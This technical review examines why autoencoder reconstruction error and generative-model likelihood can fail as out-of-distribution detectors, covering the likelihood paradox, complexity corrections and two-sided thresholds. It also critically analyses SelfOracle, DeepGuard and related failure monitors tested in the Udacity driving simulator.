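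d = (x₁ − x₂)² / 4

For a 1% false-alarm rate, θ is 0.033. This value is exact for these data, with no error from fitting or from having too few calibration samples.

| Input | Copy | Error | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.0625 | yes |
| (1000, 1000) | (1000, 1000) | 0 | no |

The detector flags a point slightly off the line but accepts a point on the line that is hundreds of times farther out than nominal inputs normally reach. Changing θ does not fix this, because the reconstruction error at (1000, 1000) is 0. Only a negative threshold would flag that point, and it would also flag every other input. If all invalid inputs lay on the line, practically every nominal input would have a larger error than every invalid one, and the AUROC would be 0.

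Sensor readings can reach such extremes, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so images with zero reconstruction error lie within a bounded range. That range still contains many combinations of the main directions that look unlike any nominal image.

### Networks with non-linear units

Practical autoencoders are not linear, but they can have the same problem. Most use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes point out that as an input moves outward beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there. If the decoder happens to match the encoder in that region, inputs far outside the data have small reconstruction errors.

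The experiments used synthetic two-dimensional data: one cluster of 100 points, two such clusters, and a noisy parabola. The autoencoders had a one-dimensional code, and most had hidden layers of five units. With ReLU units, the reconstruction error was below 0.1 in a region well outside the single cluster, which was lower than in much of the area the nominal data occupied. The parabola gave larger regions of low error outside the data, including with a deeper network. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in the empty space between them well.

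Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs of either sign, did better. With one cluster, the region of low error ended about where the cluster did. With two clusters, a strip between them still had lower errors than many nominal points, though not all. Sigmoid units are hard to train in deep networks, so engineers mostly use ReLU.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on a few of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Its code had only two numbers, so they could search the whole code space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, fed that image back through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error.

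| Digits in training | Error of the constructed image | Smallest error on any training image |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The image from the first network shares some features with the training digits but doesn't look like any of them. The image from the second network blends a 0 and a 1. Any threshold that accepts even one training image accepts both constructed images. The reconstruction errors are probably sums over the image's 784 pixels, because an average of squared differences between pixels on a 0-to-1 scale can't exceed 1.

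This disproves the claim that a small error implies a familiar input. It also rules out the popular explanation that autoencoders copy anomalies because their codes are large enough to pass the input straight through, since this code had only two numbers. It doesn't show how often the failure matters. Bouman and Heskes built the images with the decoder, which is the most favourable way to find inputs that the autoencoder copies well, and they didn't measure a miss rate on naturally occurring invalid inputs. The failure also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and in some runs the low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. They conclude that an engineer with only nominal data can't tell whether a given network will fail, and they recommend searching the code space for such inputs before relying on a detector,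 using an optimisation method if the code is too large for a grid search.

One region they found was harmless. At the edge of the 1s, the network also reconstructed slanted 1s well, although few training images looked like them. This is desirable when filtering test images, because slanted 1s are valid inputs.

Training minimises the average error over nominal data, so a network with enough capacity should have a lower average error there than over all possible images weighted equally. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) uses this argument to explain why the error of learned image compressors tends to be high where nominal data are rare. But nearly all possible images are noise, so an autoencoder can meet this condition by reconstructing noise badly and may still reconstruct a covered lens or a distorted digit well.

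*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) gives another reason, which applies to invalid inputs made of familiar parts. Autoencoders seem to reconstruct an image piece by piece, so one trained on the digits 0 to 8 may reconstruct a 9 well because its loop and stroke also occur in those digits. The paper proposes a normalized autoencoder, which uses the reconstruction error to define a probability distribution over all inputs. Because the probabilities must add up to one, training has to raise the error outside the nominal data as well as lower it inside. In 2025, Bouman and Heskes still cited this as the kind of constraint that ordinary autoencoders lack.

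### The likelihood paradox

A related result comes from generative models that compute a likelihood, the probability density they assign to an input. A natural detector flags inputs with low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network whose density can be computed exactly. The table gives the average likelihoods in bits per value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

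| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model trained on animals and vehicles gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical animal or vehicle. VAEs and PixelCNN, another type of model, also gave house numbers higher densities. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers. Dola and colleagues took this fault into account when choosing DAIV's datasets.

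Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced most of the effect to how simple an image is. When a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored a dozen datasets, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by three sets of pictures on black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. To isolate the cause, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of the images resembled the training data. They also compressed each image with ordinary software and compared file size with likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation was below −0.9, so file size would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the model's likelihood did.

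Better training can't remove the effect. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains it through entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. If p is the nominal distribution, q the unfamiliar one and m the model, then

E_p[log m] − E_q[log m] = KL(q‖m) − KL(p‖m) + H(q) − H(p)

where H is entropy and E_p is an average over inputs from p. The left side is positive when nominal inputs have the higher likelihood on average. Suppose the model is perfect, so that KL(p‖m) is zero. The left side is still negative if H(p) exceeds H(q) by more than KL(q‖m), which can happen when the unfamiliar images are much less varied than the nominal ones.

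Even an exactly correct density model can assign a much higher density to an invalid input than to nominal ones. Suppose each nominal input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values. The log-density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for nominal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 78, and zero for an input of all zeros. The all-zero input therefore has about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical nominal input, even though in practice no nominal input will be close to all zeros.

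Newer models have the same problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, the type behind most current image generators, on CIFAR-10 and found that it too gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Kim and Yoon (2026) address the same failure in flows in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

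### Smooth and dark images

These likelihood results don't automatically apply to reconstruction error, but the two measures are closely related in a VAE, whose training objective contains the squared error as one of its two terms. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) separates two biases in VAE likelihoods. With one common type of decoder, the likelihood of a perfectly reconstructed image depends on its brightness. Squared error doesn't have this bias, because it is zero for any perfect reconstruction. The second bias does affect squared error. VAEs reconstructed high-contrast images worse than low-contrast ones, so low-contrast images tend to have small errors whether or not they are valid.

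Lowering an image's contrast can greatly reduce a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error. If m is the average nominal image, fading an image x towards it gives m + k(x − m), with k between 0 and 1. The reconstruction fades by the same factor, so the squared error is k² times the original. Suppose an invalid scene has twice the mean nominal error, which SelfOracle's rule would catch 70% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. At half contrast, its error would fall to half the mean nominal error, and it would almost always pass. Haze or a dirty lens lowers contrast in roughly this way.

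A uniform frame is even simpler, because a network can copy it perfectly by reproducing only its brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.065 from SelfOracle's worked example flags such a frame only if the copy's brightness is off by more than a quarter of the full range.

Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, measured the effect with MNIST digits. They trained detectors on one digit at a time and tested them on the other nine. A convolutional autoencoder reached an average AUROC of 0.965, but its error on an entirely black image was higher than its error on only 6.7% of the nominal test digits. For two other variants of the autoencoder, the shares were 5.9% and 4.9%. All three therefore accept the black image as a digit at any useful false-alarm rate.

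They also found that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct invalid inputs when they are in its training data. The average AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.925 when 1% of the training images were other digits, and to 0.832 when 10% were. An autoencoder trained on Dario and colleagues' runway images before they removed the invalid ones could have the same problem.

*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) tested this more cleanly by swapping the normal and anomalous data. It used simulated images of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Jets from top quarks have three prongs and light up more pixels than ordinary jets. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets detected top jets with an AUROC of 91%. When the same network was trained on top jets and used to detect ordinary ones, the AUROC was 36.5%, worse than guessing.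 In both cases the error mostly grew with the number of lit pixels, so simpler images had smaller errors even when the network had never seen that kind of jet. The 91% therefore came largely from the anomalies happening to be more complicated than the normal data. Finke and colleagues recommend running this swap on any detector before trusting a good AUROC. The swap requires only one extra training run.

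*AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses the autoencoders inside image generators to detect generated images, also reports that single-coloured areas have smaller errors than complex ones and that the error rises with complexity in real photographs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, reports that autoencoders can reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs with low error, and therefore cautions against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

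### Smaller codes and distances between codes

The most direct remedy is a smaller code, which leaves fewer directions with zero error. But it also makes the autoencoder copy nominal inputs less accurately, which raises the threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the code can shrink only from one number to none. The copy is then always the nominal mean, (0, 0), and the error is (x₁² + x₂²)/2. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 0.033 to about 3.3. The detector now flags (1000, 1000) but accepts (1, 1.5), whose error is 1.6, so neither code size flags both inputs. Finke and colleagues describe the other extreme, an autoencoder that copies every input perfectly and is useless as a detector.

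A small code also doesn't guarantee high error on invalid inputs, since Bouman and Heskes found their low-error images with a code of two numbers. They mention a related 2019 design by Gong and colleagues, in which the decoder works from a stored set of nominal patterns. They write that this design can limit the reconstruction of anomalies, but that the network reconstructs everything else much worse and is harder to train.

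Another remedy keeps the code and measures how far it lies from the codes of nominal inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the code of (1000, 1000) is more than a thousand standard deviations from the mean, so this score catches it. The score misses (1, 1.5) because that input has the same code as (1.25, 1.25), an ordinary point on the line. A detector can use both this distance and reconstruction error, since each can detect invalid inputs that the other misses.

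*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues, 2026) compares the two scores on network traffic records, some of them attacks. Its VAE has a code of eight numbers and was trained only on normal traffic. A factor β sets how strongly training pulls the codes towards the prior. The distance score is the average distance from an input's code to the k nearest training codes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four runs, with k = 5,000.

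| β | Distance between codes | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.00001 | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The distance score is slightly better than reconstruction error when the pull toward the prior is weak, but clearly worse when it is strong, probably because the prior crowds normal and hostile traffic into the same space. Reconstruction error hardly changes with the strength of the pull. With only the single nearest code (k = 1), the distance score was worse at every β. Baptiste and colleagues compared all these settings on the attacks, so an engineer without examples of attacks couldn't have picked the best one in advance, and its gain is under two points. They also found that each score correctly classified some normal traffic that the other got wrong, and they suggest combining the two.

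Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances in the code space are generally reliable, because a constructed anomaly can have a code close to those of nominal inputs. One of their two MNIST images, a blend of 0 and 1, had a code near nominal codes where the two classes meet, so a distance score could well fail to detect it. The other image's code lay outside the nominal codes.

### Errors on learned features

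Pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, because shifting an image by one pixel can greatly change its squared error without changing its meaning. One alternative is to compute each image's features with a network pretrained on a very large collection and look for unusual features instead of unusual pixels.

Ding and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on the features of ImageNet photographs, their nominal data, and scored new images by their likelihood under the model. They used four other collections as unfamiliar images. The result depended almost entirely on which network supplied the features.

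| Source of the features | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of nominal ones are |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.2% | 32% |
| DINO | 87.2% | 57% |
| MAE | 63.8% | 80% |

All three networks learned without labels. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden parts of an image pixel by pixel, so its poor result suggests that features learned for copying pixels share some of the weakness of pixel errors. DINO and DINOv2 learn to give different views of the same image similar features. With DINOv2, simply measuring the distance to the nearest nominal features gave an average AUROC of 93.1%, about the same as the diffusion model, so the scoring method matters little compared with the features.

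Even the best version misses about a third of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. On ImageNet-O, the collection closest to the nominal data, it misses 63%. The approach also needs a network pretrained on data that resemble the domain, and such a network may not exist for radar surveys or neutron measurements.

### Correcting for simplicity

If simple images score too well, one can correct the score for how simple each image is. Serrà and colleagues take the model's negative log-likelihood in bits per value and subtract the size of the compressed image in the same unit. A flat blue picture gets a high likelihood from the model, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so the corrected score no longer marks it as familiar. The corrected score compares the trained model with a general-purpose compressor and is low only if the trained model predicts the image better. The table shows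 AUROCs for two types of model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
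| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction resolves the paradox for simple images. It helps much less with photographs about as complex as the training data, and in one case it makes the result worse.

Ren and colleagues corrected the likelihood by dividing it by the likelihood under a second model trained on noisy images, but Chauhan and colleagues say this works poorly with VAEs. Xiao and colleagues re-optimised the encoder for every input and measured how much the likelihood improved. That takes 50 to 100 times as long as the correction Chauhan and colleagues propose, which is to subtract the score a perfect copy of the same image would get. Chauhan and colleagues also stretch the contrast of every image before scoring it, so that its 5th and 95th percentiles of brightness become 0 and 1. With both steps, a VAE trained on clothing separated clothing from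 digits perfectly. In a driving monitor, the stretching could hide a reason to raise an alarm, because it makes a dark or hazy frame look more like a clear one.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extended a complexity correction to diffusion models, with results comparable to the best generative methods of the time. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of correction and notes that they all still reduce an input to one or a few numbers. Kim and Yoon write that existing likelihood scores often perform worse either when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the nominal ones or when they are more complex.

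Kim and Yoon add random noise to each input before the flow scores it, which makes simple images more complex. When they added noise with a standard deviation above about 0.01 only to house numbers, the AUROC of a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from near 0 to near 1. A real detector has no labels showing which inputs need noise, so they compare each input's features, taken from a pretrained network, with stored features of nominal images, and add more noise the less similar the features are. With this method, the flow gave nominal images higher likelihoods than invalid ones on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The flow's only information about the input is then the amount of noise, so the detection comes from the pretrained features.

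Finke and colleagues tried to correct reconstruction error by taking the fourth root of every pixel value, which brightened faint pixels and made images with only a few bright pixels harder to reconstruct. The AUROC for detecting ordinary jets among top jets rose from 36.5% to 68.6%, but the AUROC for detecting top jets among ordinary jets fell from 91.2% to 74.4%. None of their detectors found ordinary jets better than a rule that counts lit pixels, so the improvement was also less than it seems.

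### Flagging unusually small errors

The blank input in the 3,072-value example is easy to recognise because its likelihood is far too high for nominal data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether likelihoods are typical of nominal data, and treating unusually high values as suspicious as well as unusually low ones. The test handled several of the cases in which models had given high likelihoods to invalid images of house numbers and digits. It works on batches of inputs from the same source, but Chauhan and colleagues report that it does relatively poorly on single inputs, which are what a monitor or filter has to judge.

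The same idea applies to reconstruction error and needs only a second threshold. If errors follow SelfOracle's Gamma distribution with shape 15, a two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate, split equally between the tails, flags errors below 0.46 or above 1.79 times the nominal mean, while the ordinary test flags errors above 1.70 times that mean. The table gives the detection rates when the errors on invalid inputs follow a Gamma distribution with the same shape and a different mean.

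| Mean error of invalid inputs (nominal = 1) | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 22% |
| 2 | 70% | 63% |

The two-sided test detects six or seven percentage points fewer of the badly reconstructed invalid inputs than the one-sided test, but 41 points more of the well-reconstructed ones. This trade is worthwhile if enough invalid inputs are simpler than the nominal data, which is probably the case for a camera that can fog up or lose its picture. The two-sided test would also reject both constructed images in Bouman and Heskes's experiment, because their errors were far below the smallest nominal error. Neither test detects an invalid input whose error falls in the ordinary range.

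*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on maps of how matter bends the light of distant galaxies. Entrants have to detect maps simulated under different physical assumptions from the training maps, without seeing any examples of such maps. The organisers' autoencoder compresses each map of 1,424 by 176 pixels to eight numbers, and they treat a map as suspect if its reconstruction error is significantly larger or smaller than the training errors. The score is the average detection rate at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%.

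| Baseline method | Score |
|---|---|
| Power spectrum (how clumpy matter is at each scale) | 0.214 |
| Autoencoder | 0.131 |
| Convolutional network | 0.105 |
| Random guessing | 0.013 |

The autoencoder does ten times better than chance but still misses about 87% of the altered maps on average. A statistic that cosmologists have long used does better. Dai and colleagues don't give a score for a one-sided version, so it's unclear how much the lower threshold contributed. Both methods are starting points for competition entrants, who had until October 2026 to improve on them.

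### Inputs chosen to pass

All these remedies concern invalid inputs that arise by accident, but someone may also select invalid inputs because they pass the detector. The false-alarm rate depends only on nominal data, so even a perfectly calibrated ε doesn't limit the share of these selected inputs that get through. A miss rate measured on accidental failures doesn't apply to them either, because nobody picked those failures for their small errors. Security researchers have defeated published detectors of this kind.

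## Tests in driving simulators

Most driving experiments use simulators because public image sets from real roads contain no crashes to predict, and most test accidental hazards such as rain and darkness. The SelfOracle experiment by Stocco and colleagues measured the achieved false-alarm rate and the share of failures the monitor missed.

### The SelfOracle experiment

The experiment used the open-source Udacity simulator, in which a neural network can steer a car around a closed track. The researchers tested three networks: DAVE-2, which Nvidia designed, and Chauffeur and Epoch, from a public Udacity competition. They drove ten laps on each of three tracks in sunshine, at no more than 30 miles an hour, and trained the networks on the recordings until each could drive several laps without a failure.

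They then extended the simulator to change the light and weather during a drive. The sun and moon circle the track, moving the shadows, and a full day and night pass in 60 seconds. Rain, snow and fog are clouds of particles that travel with the car. Rain ranges from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and snow from 100 to 800. The intensity rises and falls gradually in a 60-second loop, so the car drives the same stretch of road in both mild and severe weather.

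The simulations covered eight conditions: sunshine, the day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. With three networks and three tracks, this makes 72 simulations of two laps each. They produced 778,592 images, 122,432 of them in sunshine. The simulator registered a failure whenever the car hit an object or left the road, then put the car back on the track at the next waypoint.

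The tests of SelfOracle used five reconstructors. Four were autoencoders that read one frame at a time: one with a single hidden layer, one with five layers, a convolutional one and a VAE. The fifth was an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, which predicted the current frame from the frames before it. The results were almost the same whether the monitor's moving average covered 4 frames or 15.

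For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier testing tool whose code was not available. The check extracts features from each image with a pretrained network, reduces them to three numbers and measures how far these are from the nearest training images. It took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for an autoencoder.

### How the experiment scored alarms

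Scoring took place afterwards on the recorded images, in windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm in the 50 frames before a failure comes too late to count, because a driver or a safety system would need this reaction period of more than four seconds to act. The monitor has to raise its alarm in the 30 frames before the reaction period, called the anomalous window. Earlier windows count as normal, and an alarm in one of them is a false alarm. The 60 frames after a failure are excluded because the car is still recovering.

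Under these rules, an alarm ten seconds before a crash counts as false, although it would probably help a driver. The rules also leave out some failures. The dataset contains 765 crashes and departures from the road, but the results cover 526 anomalous windows, presumably because the other failures followed too soon after an earlier one.

The table gives the totals over all three networks, in per cent except for the AUROC. "Weather" means the runs with injected darkness, rain, snow or fog.

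| Method | AUROC | Failures predicted, ε = 5% | False alarms in weather | False alarms in sunshine | Failures predicted, ε = 1% | False alarms in weather | False alarms in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 55.9 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 59.7 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
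| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepRoad's check | 0.799 | 32.7 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

The simple autoencoder did about as well as the VAE, and slightly better at ε = 1%. Stocco and colleagues report that below 1%, detection and false alarms both fall close to zero and the monitor becomes useless. This rules out their example targets of 0.1% and 0.01%.

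### The achieved false-alarm rate

With a 5% target, the VAE's false-alarm rate in sunshine was 4.6% overall and between 4.2% and 4.9% for each of the three driving networks. Stocco and colleagues take this as empirical support for the Gamma distribution. With a 1% target, the VAE's rate was 0.2%. The deep autoencoder came close to both targets, and the convolutional autoencoder stayed well below both. DeepRoad's check, which ran inside SelfOracle in place of an autoencoder, exceeded the 1% target fourfold.

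The LSTM raised practically no false alarms in sunshine, but it also missed nine failures in ten. (According to the text, it raised no false alarms at either threshold, but the table lists 0.1% for one network at ε = 5%.) Its AUROC is almost the same as the VAE's, so it ranked the windows about as well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more failures. The procedure for setting θ from training errors put it far too high for this network, and an engineer would not have noticed the problem from the nominal results.

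The good match at 5% may be partly luck, because θ applies to single frames and the score applies to windows. Each window has 30 chances to cross the threshold, which raises the false-alarm rate, but averaging over several frames lowers it. The autoencoders were also trained on side-camera images and on flipped, shifted, shaded or brightened copies. If those are harder to reconstruct than ordinary centre-camera images, the threshold will be higher than the centre camera needs. There is no reason to expect these opposing effects to cancel at every ε. The test in sunshine also covers only nine drives, on the same tracks and in the same weather as the training data, so it gives little indication of the rate on a new track.

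The share of predicted failures is 77.0% at ε = 5%, with 4.6% false alarms in sunshine, and 55.9% at ε = 1%. The introduction of the 2019 preprint pairs the 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate in nominal driving, which these results don't support. The published version drops the claim about 1%, but its abstract still gives the 77% without any false-alarm rate.

### How long the false alarms lasted

In the runs with weather, the VAE raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones at ε = 5%, so 28% of its alarms came before a failure. At ε = 1%, it raised 294 correct alarms and 619 false ones, so 32% were correct. Stocco and colleagues expected more false alarms in these runs than in sunshine, because the injected weather is often too mild to make the car fail.

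The false-alarm rate of 11.9% understates how often the VAE's score was above θ in normal windows. Stocco and colleagues assume that one alarm hands over control, so they leave out false alarms that directly continue an earlier one. Their table allows an estimate of how many they left out. At ε = 1% the convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms, so its row contains all 16,242 normal windows. The VAE's row at ε = 5% contains only 8,649. If the other 7,593 were continuations, the VAE's score was above θ in about 53% of normal windows, and a false alarm lasted 8.4 windows on average, or about 21 seconds. The same estimate at ε = 1% is 31% of normal windows.

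Counted this way, the monitor was in alarm for 77% of the windows that preceded a failure and for 53% of those that did not. The AUROC of 0.924 can't refer to this count, because any curve through the points for the two thresholds has an area of at most 0.81 under it. Counting a long false alarm once is reasonable if the car hands over control. But a human would then be driving for about half of each drive in bad weather, including long stretches that the network could have driven safely.

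The rates in sunshine presumably follow the same counting rule. If so, the share of sunny windows above θ may be higher than 4.6%.

### Bad weather or failure?

SelfOracle's score depends on the camera image, not on how well the network drives. The results for the three networks show the consequence.

| Driving network | Anomalous windows | All alarms in weather (VAE, ε = 5%) | Share of alarms that were correct |
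|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 453 | 33% |
| Epoch | 209 | 489 | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 490 | 20% |

Chauffeur handled the weather better than Epoch and failed much less often, but the monitor raised as many alarms for Chauffeur as for Epoch. The better the driving model, the larger the share of false alarms, as one would expect if the monitor detects the weather rather than the model's failures.

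Stocco and colleagues claim that SelfOracle predicts failures up to six seconds in advance. When they moved the anomalous window further from the failure, the quality of the predictions fell only slightly, even about six seconds ahead. They call the result surprising and warn that it may come partly from the tracks, which contain "a continuously and smoothly increasing degree of injected anomalies by design". Six seconds is a tenth of the weather loop, so the rain six seconds before a crash looks much like the rain at the crash itself. A hazard that appears suddenly, such as a car pulling out, would give no such warning.

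The experiment also has no failures in good weather, because the researchers trained the networks until they drove the sunny tracks without failing. The 77% detection rate therefore applies only to failures in unfamiliar weather. A useful control would be a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the simulator's weather setting passes some level. If it predicted as many failures, the autoencoder would add nothing beyond detecting bad weather.

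A weather detector can still be useful in a car that has only learned to drive in sunshine. Because the weather changes gradually, the test is also harder than those in some earlier work. Stocco and colleagues criticise one earlier study for training on motorway scenes and testing on city streets, which are easy to tell apart.

### DeepGuard

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, used the same simulator, the same three driving networks and the same kind of Gamma threshold, and added automatic responses to the alarms. They illustrate the threshold with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but their main results are for 5%. They report that the detection rate dropped to about zero at 1%. SelfOracle's VAE still caught more than half of the failures at that target, so two similar autoencoders can perform very differently at the same ε.

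Across three networks, DeepGuard predicted 511 of 607 failures, or 84%, with 12.0% false alarms in bad weather. SelfOracle predicted 77% at the same false-alarm rate, so the gain is about seven percentage points. The DeepGuard paper's headline comparison of 93% against 77% is misleading because it sets DeepGuard's result on Chauffeur, the easiest network, against SelfOracle's total. SelfOracle reached 81% on Chauffeur. Even the seven-point gain is a rough estimate, because the paper uses previously published SelfOracle figures and DeepGuard was tested on a different set of drives. The paper's table gives no false-alarm rate for sunshine, so it doesn't show whether the 5% target held.

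The more interesting part is what happens after an alarm. DeepGuard has three levels of response, which depend on the reconstruction error:

- From 0.05 to 0.059 the car first waits for the anomaly to pass, and warns the driver if the error exceeds 0.055.
- From 0.059 to 0.069 it also slows down.
- From 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands control to the driver.

These responses prevented between 86% and 91% of the predicted failures, depending on the network and the autoencoder. With the VAE, which missed some failures, they prevented about 75% of the total. Hussain and colleagues set the limits of 0.059 and 0.069 by observing the errors at which the car drifted or crashed in the simulator. Setting θ requires only nominal data, but setting these limits requires examples of failure, and they would need to be set again for another autoencoder or another road. Slowing down in bad weather would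 prevent some crashes even without DeepGuard, and Hussain and colleagues don't compare it with a car that always drives more slowly in rain.

They also write that SelfOracle reacts only after a failure. This seems to be a misunderstanding. SelfOracle's alarms are meant to come before a failure, and the recovery period afterward is part of the scoring.

### Retraining the monitor on its own false alarms

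A monitor can also raise false alarms on familiar roads, at places that its training data barely cover. Stocco and Tonella (2022), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrain the monitor on these cases. An autoencoder needs no labels, so any image from a nominal drive can serve as new training data, but it is difficult to know which alarms were false.

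If the monitor raises an alarm while the car is driving well, they treat the alarm as probably false and use the frame in the next round of training. They tried two measures of good driving. One is the car's distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrow third one. The other is the driving network's uncertainty, estimated with MC-Dropout, which means running the network many times on the same image, here 128, with different units switched off at random. The uncertainty is high if the steering angles vary a lot between runs.

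The second measure was a weak check. The uncertainty was low for 92% of the likely false alarms, but its threshold was set at the 95% level of nominal driving, so about 95% of frames would fall below it regardless of the autoencoder's error. The network was only slightly more uncertain on frames with high reconstruction error.

Stocco and Tonella compared two ways of retraining. One duplicates the falsely flagged frames and removes some of the others. The other keeps the training set unchanged but gives more weight to images with higher reconstruction error. Weighting removed more false alarms and did less harm to the reconstruction of frames that the autoencoder already copied well. The table shows this for a VAE with a code of 16 numbers, trained with the full VAE objective. False alarms are flagged frames per sunny run, averaged over the three tracks. Detection rates are for failures in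 rain, three seconds ahead.

| | False alarms per run | Failures predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 149 | 73% | 0.84 |
| After, using the network's uncertainty | 11 | 91% | 0.95 |
| After, using distance from the road's centre | 3 | 91% | 0.95 |

Stocco and Tonella describe the starting number of false alarms as large, but they set the threshold for a false-alarm rate ε of 5%. At that rate, a run of 2,340 frames, the length they use as an example, should contain 117 false alarms, so most of the starting alarms were within what ε allows. After retraining, they kept the old threshold, and the achieved rate fell to 0.5% or less, so ε no longer described it. A new threshold set for 5% would be lower, which would bring back false alarms and probably catch more failures.

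It is less clear why retraining also raised the detection rate. With the threshold unchanged, lower errors on sunny frames alone can't raise it. Either the errors in rain rose, or the result depends on which drives the test included.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the monitor can follow a change in nominal conditions, which is the method's main purpose. The second round of sunny drives used the same tracks as the first, so the monitor may only have memorised the difficult parts of those tracks. The method also depends on the driving network. If the network drives well through scenes where it should not be trusted, those scenes enter the training data and the monitor stops flagging them. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge this risk and say that it did not occur in their tests.

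Before any retraining, the autoencoder trained on plain squared error had an average AUROC of 0.80 with a code of 2 numbers and 0.93 with a code of 16. Stocco and Tonella now consider the SelfOracle VAE's code of 2 too small. In this range, a larger code mostly helped the network reconstruct the road, though it can also help a network reconstruct invalid inputs. Stocco and Tonella also stopped training the autoencoder on shaded and brightened images, since these teach it to reconstruct changes it should flag.

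### Monitors that look inside the driving network

SelfOracle treats the driving network as a black box. Other monitors use the network's internal signals, on the theory that these show more directly when it is having difficulty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares uncertainty-based monitors with SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor that computes attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the network's decision. ThirdEye turns a map into a score either by averaging its pixels or by running it through an autoencoder and taking the reconstruction error. The second option applies SelfOracle's method to attention maps instead of camera images. The paper criticizes ThirdEye because computing the maps while the car is driving takes considerable time.

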